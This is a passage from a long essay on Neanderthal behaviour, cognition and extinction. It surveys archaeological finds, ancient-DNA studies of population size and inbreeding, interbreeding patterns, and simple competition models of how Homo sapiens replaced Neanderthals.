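Cord also shows how patchy the Homo sapiens record is. According to *Unveiling bast fiber production in Upper Paleolithic North China* (2026), the next oldest pieces, from Israel and from Lascaux in France, are only about 19,000 and 17,000 years old. People must have made cord in between. *Rope making in the Aurignacian of Central Europe* (Conard and Rots, 2024) identifies a perforated ivory baton from Hohle Fels in Germany, more than 35,000 years old, as a tool for making rope, but the rope has not survived.

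### The stalagmite rings at Bruniquel

In Bruniquel cave in south-western France, 336 metres from the entrance, someone broke stalagmites into about 400 pieces, weighing more than two tonnes, and arranged them in two rings and several piles. Some pieces are burnt. In 2016, Jacques Jaubert and colleagues dated the structures to about 176,500 years ago with the uranium-thorium method. Water carries uranium into a growing stalagmite but hardly any thorium. The uranium decays into thorium at a known rate, so the proportion of the two gives the age. Jaubert's team dated both the broken stalagmites and the new growth that had sealed them, so the date is unlikely to be far wrong.

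The cave contains no human bones from that time. Jaubert's team attributes the rings to Neanderthals because no other people are known to have lived in western Europe then. The rings' purpose is unknown, so they are not good evidence of ritual. They do show that people took light far underground and moved a lot of stone to a common design, which would have been hard without some agreement on what they were doing. No comparable Homo sapiens structure of that age is known.

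### Hunting, fat and plant food

Researchers no longer think Neanderthals were poor hunters. The wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany come from a site where groups hunted together. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) redates the spears to about 200,000 years ago. Villa and Roebroeks cite several sites with evidence of the broader diet Longrich describes, which included small game and plants.

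The best evidence that Neanderthals hunted large prey comes from Neumark-Nord, a former lakeland in eastern Germany. In 2023, Sabine Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues described the bones of more than 70 straight-tusked elephants that Neanderthals had butchered there about 125,000 years ago. The elephants' ages and sexes suggest hunting, which cut marks alone can't distinguish from scavenging. Most were adult males, whereas natural deaths would have left more young, old and female animals. Males probably lived alone, which would have made them easier to attack.

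The team estimates that a ten-tonne elephant would have provided at least 2,500 daily portions of food, enough to feed 25 people for 100 days, which is far longer than fresh meat lasts. Either Neanderthals gathered in larger groups than archaeologists usually suppose, or they preserved the meat, or they left most of it to rot. Preserving it would be the kind of food storage that Wynn and Coolidge regard as a sign of enhanced working memory, but archaeologists can't tell from the bones which of the three happened.

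Lutz Kindler and colleagues reported in 2025 that Neanderthals at another spot in the same landscape had gathered bones from at least 172 large animals and smashed them into tens of thousands of small pieces. The team thinks the Neanderthals simmered the pieces in water to extract the fat, which hunters need because a diet of lean meat alone can be fatal. No cooking vessels survive, but vessels made of bark or hide would have decayed. The team infers the simmering from the small size of the pieces, the choice of bones, and signs of heat. If the team is right, the technique is about 100,000 years older than previous evidence had shown.

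Neanderthals also worked bone, which Klein listed among the signs of modern behaviour. Two late sites in France contained specialised bone tools for smoothing hides. Mateo-Lomba, Ollé and colleagues (2024), in *First identification of a Neanderthal bone spear point through an interdisciplinary analysis*, identified a bone weapon tip from Abric Romaní. Abrams, Auguste and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest evidence of Neanderthal multifunctional bone tool production*, described tools made from the remains of a cave lion. These finds are few compared with the bone tools of the Upper Palaeolithic, but they show that Neanderthals could make such tools.

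### Burying the dead

The argument over Neanderthal burial began with the skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints. Most specialists now accept that some Neanderthals buried some of their dead, although *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (2025) notes that several researchers doubt the practice was common.

The newest evidence is from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes at least five Neanderthals from 70,000 to 75,000 years ago. They lay behind a large upright boulder in a space about 1.5 metres long, 1 metre wide and 1 metre deep. Sediment separates some of the bodies, so they did not all die together. Someone dug a shallow hollow for one of them. The newly described individual, Shanidar A, lay in a natural channel with no sign of digging.

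The best-known claim about the cave, that mourners laid flowers on one of these bodies, is no longer well supported. Pomeroy and colleagues still infer from the repeated use of such a small space that it had a special meaning, but it might also have been a convenient hollow beside an obvious landmark. Either way, survivors brought their dead to the same spot several times, probably within a few generations, so somebody remembered it or told others about it.

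Shanidar A also has a round hole, about 15 millimetres across, in the left shoulder blade. The cracks around it and the bevelled edge at the back suggest that a wooden spear went in through the chest around the time of death. The wound could have come from a hunting accident or a killing. An older injury had split a front tooth, and hardened plaque covers the broken surface, so this person lived for some time after that injury, perhaps with help.

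Neanderthals and Homo sapiens of the same period both buried their dead, so burial does not distinguish them. Homo sapiens buried their dead at Skhul and Qafzeh before Neanderthals are known to have lived in that part of the Levant. *The first Neanderthal remains from an open-air Middle Palaeolithic site* reports that the two populations there made similar tools and used caves in similar ways for living and burial, and that archaeologists can't tell the two apart without bones.

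### Pigments, ornaments and cave paintings

Neanderthals and their ancestors long used mineral pigments. *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* (2025) lists 77 pieces of ochre, some ground or scraped, from Terra Amata in France, dating to about 380,000 years ago. It finds that the marks left by working Neanderthal pigments differ little from those at African sites of the same age or older. Pigment use does not necessarily show symbolism, because these minerals also have practical uses. Ochre can thicken glue and may protect against insects and sunburn, and powdered manganese dioxide, a black mineral, makes wood easier to light.

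Ornaments are better evidence, because they have few practical uses. At Krapina in Croatia, Neanderthals removed eight talons from white-tailed eagles about 130,000 years ago. In 2015, Davorka Radovčić and colleagues argued from cut marks and polished patches that someone had strung them together. The talons have no holes, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one. If they were jewellery, they are far older than any contact with Homo sapiens in Europe, and Mithen's view that Neanderthals could not combine technical and social thinking would be hard to defend.

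The most disputed claim is that Neanderthals painted caves. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues used uranium-thorium dating on mineral crusts covering red markings in three Spanish caves, La Pasiega, Maltravieso and Ardales. The markings include a ladder-like design and the outline of a hand. Some of the crusts formed more than 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before Homo sapiens settled permanently in Europe, and the paint beneath them must be older.

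Critics have two main objections. First, water can wash uranium out of a crust after it has formed, which raises the ratio of thorium to uranium and makes the crust look too old. Edwige Pons-Branchu and colleagues found signs of this in crusts from Nerja, another Spanish cave. Second, Maxime Aubert and colleagues questioned whether some of the dated crusts really lay on top of the paint. Hoffmann's team answered that it had sampled several layers of a crust where it could, and that the ages increased with depth, which would not reliably happen if uranium had washed out. This defence is reasonable, but other laboratories would need to confirm such early dates with a second method.

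Evidence from another French cave, La Roche-Cotard in the Loire valley, avoids the problem. Someone drew patterns of lines and dots in its soft wall with their fingers. In 2023, Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues dated the sediment that had closed the entrance and concluded that nobody could have entered after about 57,000 years ago. All the tools inside are Mousterian. Neanderthals therefore probably marked cave walls, whether or not they made the Spanish paintings.

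### What only Homo sapiens left behind

None of these Neanderthal marks clearly depicts anything. A pebble from San Lázaro in Spain, with a red fingerprint where a nose might be, may represent a face, but the resemblance is slight. Homo sapiens made clear depictions, including a painted scene of a pig and human-like figures on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, which is at least 51,200 years old, and the ivory lion-man from Germany, which is about 40,000 years old. Archaeologists have excavated hundreds of Neanderthal sites, and ivory and stone last well, so poor preservation can't easily explain the lack of even one clear Neanderthal carved figure.

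Homo sapiens also used symbolic objects more often and for longer than Neanderthals did. Shell beads are found from Morocco to South Africa, and the earliest are about 150,000 years old. People at Diepkloof engraved the same few patterns on ostrich eggshell for thousands of years, and excavators found hundreds of the pieces. Neanderthal ornaments are scattered in time and place, and no two sets clearly belong to the same tradition. Population size could explain part of the difference, since a larger population would leave proportionally more beads. But archaeologists have searched Europe more thoroughly than Africa, which should have favoured Neanderthal finds.

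Weapons may also have differed. Small stone and bone points from Sibudu in South Africa, more than 60,000 years old, could be arrowheads. In 2023, Laure Metz and colleagues argued that tiny points from Grotte Mandrin, found in the layer that Slimak attributes to Homo sapiens, were arrowheads too. Some are less than a centimetre wide, too light to do much damage on a hand-thrown spear. If Metz and colleagues are right, people with bows lived in the Rhône valley 54,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals who later lived there never adopted them. This is the best evidence of a technical difference between the two populations at the same time and place, although it depends on who made the points and how they used them.

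Eyed needles are weaker evidence. They make it much easier to sew close-fitting clothes, which mattered in an ice age, but the earliest known ones, from Siberia, are about 40,000 years old. Needles appear in western Europe only long after the Neanderthals had gone, so they can't have helped Homo sapiens replace the Neanderthals there.

### Who made the Châtelperronian

If Neanderthals made the bone tools and pendants of the Châtelperronian, these objects would suggest that their cognition was closer to that of Homo sapiens. Some archaeologists have proposed that Neanderthals invented them, others that Neanderthals copied Homo sapiens, and others that the objects slipped down from later layers at the Grotte du Renne.

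Mixing can't explain the whole tradition. Villa and Roebroeks point to Canaule II, an open-air site in France with a single thin layer, where excavators could fit many of the stone pieces back together. The tools there are all of Upper Palaeolithic type, with no Mousterian ones. But we can't tell from the site who made them. In 2025, François Bachellerie and colleagues reported pierced shells and pigments from a Châtelperronian layer at Saint-Césaire, at least 42,000 years old. This find makes it harder to dismiss the ornaments at the Grotte du Renne as strays from other layers, but it doesn't establish which species wore the ornaments.

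Those who think Neanderthals copied Homo sapiens say it would be an "impossible coincidence" for Neanderthals to invent ornaments just as Homo sapiens arrived, after almost 300,000 years of monotony. Villa and Roebroeks answer that pigments, ornaments, special bone tools and complex glue were already part of Neanderthal life. They think ideas may have spread without close contact. At Quinçay, for example, the Châtelperronian layers contain small blades made in a very specific way and of a type typical of early Homo sapiens in Europe.

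If Neanderthals copied the objects, they could at least learn to make them and saw a reason to. The bone from Arcy-sur-Cure now makes it more likely that Homo sapiens made them all, in which case the richest set of ornaments attributed to Neanderthals is not theirs. The Krapina talons, the tar and the Bruniquel rings are too old to be affected by this dispute.

### Whether the gap requires different minds

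We can test what the remaining differences mean by looking for equally large ones among people whose minds nobody thinks were different. Farmers from the Near East reached Europe about 7,500 years ago and displaced many of the hunter-gatherers there. Villa and Roebroeks point out that archaeologists do not explain this by saying that the hunter-gatherers were less intelligent. In southern Scandinavia, Homo sapiens went on hunting and gathering for about 1,500 years after farming had reached central Europe. Wynn and Coolidge thought that Neanderthals' similar failure to adopt their neighbours' way of life pointed to a different mind.

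The stone tools of Homo sapiens have also differed greatly from place to place. Between 29,000 and 25,700 years ago, people at Strathalan Cave in South Africa were still using Middle Stone Age techniques, which are much older than the blades and bladelets of Europe. By then, Europeans had been carving ivory for more than 10,000 years. The Tasmanians had neither needles nor bows. No figurative art from Africa is as old as the last Neanderthals, so if such art were the test of cognition, the Africans who lived at the same time as the Neanderthals would fail it too.

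Neanderthals differ more from recent societies in how little art and ornament they left than in how simple their tools were. Even the Tasmanians, who had the simplest equipment on record, made shell necklaces, and no recent society is known to have lacked both art and ornament. Neanderthals left very little of either in more than 300,000 years, which is the strongest archaeological argument that their minds differed in some way.

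Early Homo sapiens pose a problem for that argument. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but the oldest known beads are only half that age. Either those early people did not yet have modern minds, as Klein would say, or people with modern minds could live for 150,000 years without leaving ornaments that archaeologists can find, in which case Neanderthals could have done so too.

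## Whether the last Neanderthals were isolated and in decline

If Neanderthals lived in small groups that seldom met, this could explain why they left so few ornaments, and perhaps why they disappeared, even if they were as intelligent as Homo sapiens. Geneticists can test the idea because the size of a population affects the DNA of its members. Some Neanderthal genomes come from groups that seem to have been cut off for tens of thousands of years. But the largest genetic study of late Neanderthals, which used remains from Belgium and France, found that their groups were well connected.

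### How a genome reveals group size

People inherit one copy of most of their genome from each parent, and geneticists count how often the two copies differ. In a small population many variants disappear by chance, so after enough generations the copies differ at few positions. If the population has stayed the same size for a long time, the share of positions that differ is about

H = 4Nμ

where μ is the chance that a position mutates in one generation and N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the observed diversity, and it is usually far below the head count.

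Bossoms Mesa and colleagues sequenced one Neanderthal from Goyet in detail and found 1.51 differences per 10,000 positions between the two copies of its genome. This implies an effective population size of about 2,600, using their mutation rate of 0.5 per billion positions per year and 29 years per generation. Ancient Homo sapiens had 6 to 8 differences per 10,000 positions, which gives an effective population size of 10,000 to 14,000.

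Genetic diversity is a poor guide to the size of the Neanderthal population in its last few thousand years. A population of N breeding individuals loses only 1/(2N) of its diversity in each generation, so its diversity reflects an average over a very long time. If the Neanderthals had crashed from 2,600 breeding individuals to 200 and stayed there for 100 generations, or 2,900 years, they would still have kept 78% of their diversity.

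Inbreeding shows up in DNA much faster. If a child's parents are related, the child can inherit the same piece of DNA from both, so that its two copies of that stretch are identical. Inherited pieces get shorter over the generations, as the Neanderthal segments in early Homo sapiens did, so a long identical stretch means the parents shared a recent ancestor. Geneticists measure the length in centimorgans (cM), and one centimorgan has a 1% chance of breaking in each generation. When first cousins have a child, six parent-to-child steps separate the child's two copies, and the identical stretches average 100/6, or about 17 cM. If the shared ancestor lived 20 generations before the child, there are 40 steps and the average is 2.5 cM.

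### Small groups in Siberia

The best evidence of small groups comes from the Altai Mountains, at the eastern end of the Neanderthal range. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* compares how much of each genome lies in identical stretches. The figure for Goyet, from Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, depends on how many sequencing errors they assume.

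| Individual | Approximate age (years) | Genome in identical stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Denisova 17, Altai | 110,000 | 24% |
| Denisova 5, Altai | 120,000 | 20% |
| Chagyrskaya 8, Altai | 80,000 | 20% |
| Vindija 33.19, Croatia | 45,000 | 14% |
| Goyet, Belgium | 45,000 | 7–22% |
| Three ancient Homo sapiens | 45,000 to 7,000 | 1–6% |

All three Altai individuals had recent ancestors who were closely related to each other. The parents of Denisova 5 were as closely related as half-siblings, according to *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?*. The Altai study modelled groups that exchanged some members, and found that the Altai individuals probably came from groups of fewer than 50 people. The Vindija woman and a Homo sapiens man who lived in Siberia about 45,000 years ago came from larger groups.

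*Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* describes 11 individuals from Chagyrskaya Cave, including a father and his daughter. As much as a third of these people's genomes consisted of long stretches where the copies inherited from each parent were identical. But their Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, were about ten times less varied than their mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother. The best explanation is that women often moved between communities while men stayed, so even these small groups had ties to others.

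The Altai Neanderthals also differed strongly from those in the west. Geneticists measure such differences with the fixation index, which runs from 0 for populations with the same variants at the same frequencies to 1 for populations that share none. The index is 0.30 between the two Denisova Cave Neanderthals and western ones, slightly higher than the 0.27 between the Mbuti of central Africa and the highlanders of New Guinea, two of the most different living populations. The two Neanderthal groups had been separated for much less time than those living populations, which is consistent with small populations, because chance changes how common variants are faster in small groups.

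These people lived on the edge of the Neanderthal range, tens of thousands of years before the replacement. They show that some Neanderthals lived in tiny groups, but the last ones in Europe may have lived differently.

### Thorin and his age

One late Neanderthal from France seems to have belonged to an extremely isolated population. In 2015, excavators at Grotte Mandrin began finding the remains of an adult man, whom they nicknamed Thorin. In *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024) report that he lived between about 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, probably early in that period. His lineage had split from those of other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago, and they found no sign of mixing since. If there was none, his ancestors spent some 50,000 years apart from Neanderthals in neighbouring regions.

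The claim of isolation depends on Thorin's age. His mitochondrial DNA has few mutations for a Neanderthal who lived about 50,000 years ago, and suggests an age of about 100,000 years. If he was that old, he was an early Neanderthal whose lineage had barely separated from the others. Radiocarbon can't settle this, because contamination with 0.2% modern carbon would make a 100,000-year-old bone appear to be about 50,000 years old. But Slimak and colleagues also dated one of his teeth by its uranium and radiation damage, which modern carbon doesn't affect. They got about 48,000 years, with an upper limit of 53,000. The chemistry of another tooth fits a cold, open landscape, as expected for that time. The late date is therefore more likely.

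Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that a tooth from Couvin in Belgium belonged to a second member of this maternal lineage. Animal bones from the same layer date the tooth to between 49,700 and 44,200 years ago, yet its DNA, like that of the first find, looks more than 100,000 years old. Mitochondrial DNA may have changed unusually slowly in this lineage, or the dates for both finds may be too young. If the dates are right, the lineage was not confined to one valley, and some of its members lived close to other late Neanderthals.

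At El Sidrón in northern Spain, another western site, excavators found the remains of at least 13 individuals, about 49,000 years old. *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity* describes them as a small community in which women had joined the men's group. Several have unusual bones, which *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* attributes to inbreeding. Hardship before birth or in childhood could also have caused them, but the young people there had grown about as well as Homo sapiens children do.

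### What an effective size of 2,400 means

Recent work has also lowered the estimate of how many Neanderthals there were. *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024) finds that 2.5 to 3.7% of Neanderthal DNA came from Homo sapiens, less than Reich's figure of about 5%. Most of this DNA came from contacts long before the replacement. It had made Neanderthals look more diverse, and so more numerous, than they were. Correcting for this, the Princeton geneticist Joshua Akey and his team lowered the effective population size from about 3,400 to 2,400, as Fuller-Wright reports in *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*. Akey calls this a reduction of "10 or 20%", but these figures give a reduction of 29%.

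Even the lowest head-count estimate, 5,000, is about twice this effective size. Part of the gap may come from local extinctions. Fernando Villanea, a population geneticist, says in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that Neanderthals often died out in one place and that others then resettled it. When most groups leave no descendants, later generations descend only from the few that do, so genetic diversity stays low even if the head count is fairly high. A low effective size could therefore reflect frequent local extinctions as much as a small population.

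### One lineage after 65,000 years ago

The largest known disaster of this kind may have happened during a very cold period that began about 75,000 years ago. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) sequenced mitochondrial DNA from ten Neanderthals and compared it with 49 published sequences. Earlier Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages. Of the 22 late ones, all but Thorin and an individual from Les Cottés in France belonged to one lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago (with 95% probability, between 76,000 and 56,000). Fotiadou and colleagues infer that one group survived the cold in southwestern France and that its descendants then spread across Europe.

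A population can lose lineages without a disaster. If its size is constant, n maternal lines traced back in time merge into k after an average of 2F(1/k − 1/n) generations, where F is the number of breeding women. With Akey's figure of 2,400 breeding individuals, F is 1,200, so the lines of 22 people should merge into three after about 690 generations, or 20,000 years. Most of the 22 lived around 45,000 years ago, so their lines could trace back to three women living 65,000 years ago even if the population had been small all along. Fotiadou and colleagues allow for this possibility.

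The better evidence for an upheaval is geographical. One lineage spread from Spain to the Caucasus, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Archaeological sites were also most concentrated in southern France between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, and afterwards they spread out again. The spread remained when Fotiadou and colleagues sampled equal numbers of sites from each period, so it doesn't just reflect the larger number of known later sites. In the Caucasus, too, a genetically distant group replaced the earlier Neanderthals, according to *Genomic analysis of a novel Neanderthal from Mezmaiskaya Cave*. If this account is right, Neanderthals once disappeared from most of Europe and then returned, at a time when no other humans had settled there.

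Fotiadou and colleagues also report a second fall, from which Neanderthals did not recover. They used the branching of the family tree to estimate how the effective number of mothers changed over time. This number began to drop sharply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago.

This result is less secure than the turnover because it relies on a single stretch of DNA and a method that treats Neanderthals as a single, freely mixing population. If they lived in separate groups and several samples come from the same group, those samples will share recent ancestors, and the method can show a decline that never happened.

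Even if the fall was real, it would not show why Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals, because every explanation predicts a drop in Neanderthal numbers before extinction. It would help to know whether the fall began before Homo sapiens arrived. According to these dates, it began after Homo sapiens had reached Ranis but before they settled permanently in France and northern Spain. The dates are too uncertain to show which event mattered.

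### Connected groups in Belgium and France

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. The detailed genome from Goyet has no excess of stretches longer than 10 centimorgans where the two copies of a chromosome are identical, so this individual's parents were not close relatives. Neanderthals from different Belgian sites were genetically similar, and those who lived closer together tended to be more alike, as happens when neighbouring groups exchange members.

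The Goyet and Vindija individuals were genetically almost as similar as members of one population, though their caves are more than 900 kilometres apart. This similarity alone does not show that their groups stayed in contact, because their ancestors had separated only about 54,000 years ago and they would have been similar even if the groups had never met again. The lack of long stretches where an individual's two copies of DNA are identical is better evidence of contact. In a small group that was isolated for long, people would have had to mate with relatives, and their children would have inherited such stretches.

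None of the Goyet individuals were close relatives, unlike those at Chagyrskaya. But this is weak evidence of a large community, because the bones come from people who were eaten, probably after arriving from elsewhere, and who may never have lived together.

The Belgian data also count against the idea that harmful mutations built up until the population collapsed, which *Q&A* had called a "mutational meltdown". Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared earlier and later Neanderthals on three measures of genetic load, the burden of harmful mutations in a population, and found no significant increase in any of them. With so few detailed genomes, a small increase could have gone unnoticed. Neanderthals probably did carry a heavier load than Homo sapiens, but they had done so for a very long time, so the load alone can't explain why they disappeared when they did. In the simulations by Vaesen and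 colleagues, too, inbreeding alone endangered only the smallest populations.

None of this rules out a sudden fall in population at the end. The Goyet individual lived about 45,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, before the fall that Fotiadou and colleagues infer. A direct radiocarbon date of 43,000 to 42,000 years ago would place this person in the middle of that fall, but even then diversity and genetic load would have had little time to change.

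### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Cosimo Posth, senior author on the mitochondrial study, told Live Science that late Neanderthal groups were poorly connected and inbred, which would explain their low genetic diversity and the variety of their tools. This conflicts with the findings from Belgium, partly because the two teams used different kinds of DNA.

A person has up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back but gets mitochondrial DNA from only one of them. A woman who has only sons doesn't pass hers to her grandchildren. Mitochondrial DNA can therefore leave out most of a population's history. As *A question of scale* recounts, it once suggested that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens never interbred, but the first Neanderthal nuclear genome showed in 2010 that they had. Nuclear DNA comes from all of a person's recent ancestors, but it is much scarcer in old bones.

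Most late Neanderthals in the west belong to one maternal lineage, but their Y chromosomes don't group by region. Two Belgian males had Y chromosomes most like those from Chagyrskaya in Siberia, and a third's was most like that of a man from the Caucasus. One man from El Sidrón had mitochondrial DNA typical of late Neanderthals but a Y chromosome closest to Thorin's.

Mitochondrial DNA can't show inbreeding, because that requires comparing what a person inherited from each parent. Posth's team has good evidence that late Neanderthals shared a recent maternal origin, but only indirect evidence that they were inbred. The nuclear genome from Goyet is better evidence on whether they were inbred.

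Still, Belgium was only a small part of the Neanderthals' range. Its many sites lie close together, so contact was easier there than in most places. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think the region opened up only when the climate allowed, and caution that it may be a local anomaly. If Thorin's date is right, a separate lineage lived in the Rhône valley at about the same time. On Burke's habitat maps, the weakest links are in central and eastern Europe, where there are few detailed genomes from late Neanderthals. Late Neanderthals were probably isolated in some regions and connected in others.

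### Flint from far away

Stone tools can reveal contacts that DNA misses, because people can trade without having children together. *Los neandertales crearon grandes redes de intercambio para conseguir sílex* (Arrieta, 2025) describes a study of flint from El Castillo cave in northern Spain, where Neanderthals lived between 70,000 and 45,000 years ago. Most of the flint came from nearby sources such as Monte Picota, 23 kilometres away, but some came from Tercis in southwestern France, 427 kilometres away according to the study. Tercis is about 235 kilometres from the cave in a straight line, so the longer figure presumably measures a walking route.

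The archaeologists had expected a maximum of about 100 kilometres. Klein listed transporting good stone over such distances as a sign of modern behaviour, so this find weakens one of his contrasts between the two species. The distant pieces reached the cave already worked. Arrieta sees them as evidence of a complex exchange network, but a single group could have carried them on a long journey, or one person could have brought a few tools when moving to a new group. In each case, somebody knew of places far beyond the home range. It is harder to tell whether people there would have helped in a bad year.

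### Why the mixing looks one-sided

All 13 early Homo sapiens genomes from Eurasia contain Neanderthal DNA. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, but they have found no recent Homo sapiens ancestor for any of them. A hundred generations after mixing, inherited pieces of DNA still average about 1 centimorgan (cM). The longest piece Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that might have come from Homo sapiens was only 0.41 cM, which fits much older contacts.

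Four of the 13 Homo sapiens had a recent Neanderthal ancestor. If late Neanderthals had been equally likely to have a recent Homo sapiens ancestor, the chance of finding none among 16 would be about 0.3%. But the four Homo sapiens lived in what are now Romania and Bulgaria, while most of the Neanderthals lived in Belgium and France. Dates for bone tools suggest that the two species never overlapped in Belgium. If they didn't, interbreeding can't have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance there, though it may have contributed further east.

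A difference in numbers could also explain the pattern. The first Homo sapiens to leave Africa were probably few, so when they mixed with Neanderthals, all their descendants inherited some Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals were spread over a continent, and only the groups near the newcomers would have received any Homo sapiens DNA. If so, only nearby Neanderthals were absorbed, and most Neanderthal groups disappeared in some other way.

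Absorption could have been more widespread if the children of mixed couples usually grew up among Homo sapiens. Neanderthal groups would then have lost members without taking in Homo sapiens DNA. This could have happened if most mixed couples were Neanderthal men and Homo sapiens women, and children stayed with their mothers. This scenario also fits Akey's view that Neanderthals dwindled until Homo sapiens communities took in the last of them.

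However, the Neanderthal DNA in living people is closer to the Vindija woman's than to the Goyet individual's. This fits the dates from Iasi and colleagues, which also suggest that the last Neanderthals of northwestern Europe contributed little or no DNA to people today. They may have joined Homo sapiens groups that later died out, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Another possibility is that children of mixed couples were less healthy or less fertile. In that case interbreeding would have reduced Neanderthal births without absorbing many Neanderthals. But this can't have been a complete barrier, because Neanderthals already had Homo sapiens DNA from earlier contacts.

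The missing Homo sapiens ancestry counts most heavily against the dilution model of Amadei and colleagues. With an inflow of 2% a century, a third of a Neanderthal tribe's DNA would come from Homo sapiens after 2,000 years, and geneticists would very likely detect it. Amadei and colleagues suggest that the sequenced Neanderthals came from unusually isolated groups, but this is now hard to maintain for the Belgian ones, which were in contact with their neighbours. Any Homo sapiens DNA that entered one group should have spread to the others.

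## How large an advantage replacement requires

Homo sapiens probably didn't absorb the late Neanderthals of Belgium and France through interbreeding, but may have outcompeted them for food. A short calculation from ecology shows how large an advantage Homo sapiens would have needed to do so.

### Competition for one food supply

Suppose Neanderthals and Homo sapiens live on the same land and eat the same food, which can support only a certain number of people in total. As the land fills up, food runs short and both populations grow more slowly. Let C be the number of Homo sapiens, N the number of Neanderthals, and g the growth rate of Homo sapiens per generation. Neanderthals always grow slightly more slowly, by a fraction s per generation:

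dC/dt = gC and dN/dt = (g − s)N

The value of g keeps changing. It is positive when food is plentiful and negative when the land is overcrowded. But it affects both populations equally, so it cancels out of the ratio between them:

N/C = (N₀/C₀) e^(−st)

Here t is time in generations, and N₀ and C₀ are the starting numbers. The ratio falls by about the fraction s each generation, however many people the land can feed.

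For Neanderthals to go from 99% of the combined population to 1%, the ratio of Neanderthals to Homo sapiens has to fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. If Homo sapiens has a growth advantage of s per generation, this takes about ln(9,801)/s, or 9.19/s, generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years if s is 1% and 4,600 years if s is 5%.

Even 5% is a small difference in everyday terms. In a population of constant size, each couple has on average two children who grow up to have children themselves. If Homo sapiens couples averaged 2 and Neanderthal couples 1.9, ten Neanderthal couples would raise 19 such children instead of 20.

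We can also estimate the advantage from the length of the observed overlap. Archaeologists are unlikely to find a population that makes up only 1% of the people in a region, so the overlap they observe may cover only the time when Neanderthals fell from 90% to 10%. The advantage needed is then less than half as large as it would be if the same overlap covered a fall from 99% to 1%.

| Estimated overlap | s, if Neanderthals fell from 99% to 1% | s, if Neanderthals fell from 90% to 10% |
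|---|---|---|
| 14,000 years (Europe, if the Mandrin claim holds) | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 years (Europe) | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 2,900 years (France and northern Spain, longest estimate) | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,400 years (France and northern Spain, shortest estimate) | 16% | 7.8% |

The rows for France and northern Spain are less reliable than those for Europe, because a short overlap might mean only that Neanderthals had nearly disappeared before Homo sapiens arrived.

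### What could produce the advantage

The calculation is the same whatever makes one population grow faster. A 5% difference could come from greater intelligence or from better weapons that people had learned to make. Neanderthal women would have had about 5% fewer children if they gave birth every 38 months instead of every 36. A disease that killed one extra Neanderthal child in 20 would have had the same effect. We also can't convert the difference of 0.14 standard deviations predicted from brain measurements into a value of s, because nobody knows how much such a difference affected the number of surviving children.

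Immigration can make up for a small advantage or the lack of one. Suppose that in each generation Homo sapiens immigrants equal to 1% of Europe's total population arrive and replace members of both populations in proportion to their numbers. If Europe held 5,000 people, that would be 50 immigrants, or about one band. With an advantage of 1%, going from 99% Neanderthal to 1% would take about 6,600 years, instead of 23,000 without immigration. With immigration but no advantage, it would take about 11,500 years. A larger population outside Europe could therefore have replaced the Neanderthals in a plausible time even if its members were barely better at surviving in Europe.

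### Flores's estimate from death rates

The physicist J. C. Flores made a similar calculation in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1997). He gave both populations the same birth rate, which fell as the land filled up, and gave Homo sapiens a slightly lower death rate. Assuming that people lived for 30 to 40 years on average and that the extinction took 5,000 to 10,000 years, he calculated that the death rate of Homo sapiens was 0.992 to 0.997 times that of Neanderthals, a difference of less than 1%.

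That difference is too small for a full replacement. Flores defined the extinction time as the time it takes for the ratio of Neanderthals to Homo sapiens to fall by a factor of about 2.7. If Neanderthals start at 99% of the population, they still make up 97% after that time. Falling from 99% to 1% takes 9.19 times as long, or 46,000 to 92,000 years with his figures. For Neanderthals to fall that far in 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rates would have to differ by about 3 to 7%, which agrees with the calculation above.

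Flores also compared his result with toolmaking data. By one count, a Neanderthal flint knife took about 111 blows in four stages and a Homo sapiens knife took 251 in nine, so the ratio of Neanderthal to Homo sapiens blows per stage was 0.995. He called this "curiously close" to his own figure, but there is no reason to expect blows per stage to match death rates.

His equations are more useful for understanding competitive exclusion, the principle that two species living on exactly the same resources can't coexist indefinitely. The Neanderthals still died out when he added a steady inflow of Homo sapiens, or let Homo sapiens spread across the land as an advancing front. In a model like this, any lasting advantage leads to replacement, and its size affects only how long that takes.

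### Whether they competed for the same food

If the two populations relied on partly different food or land, even a permanent advantage might not have been enough for one to replace the other. Suppose each Homo sapiens reduces the food available to Neanderthals only half as much as another Neanderthal would, and vice versa. Each population then competes mainly with itself, and both can survive indefinitely unless the land can support more than twice as many of one as of the other.

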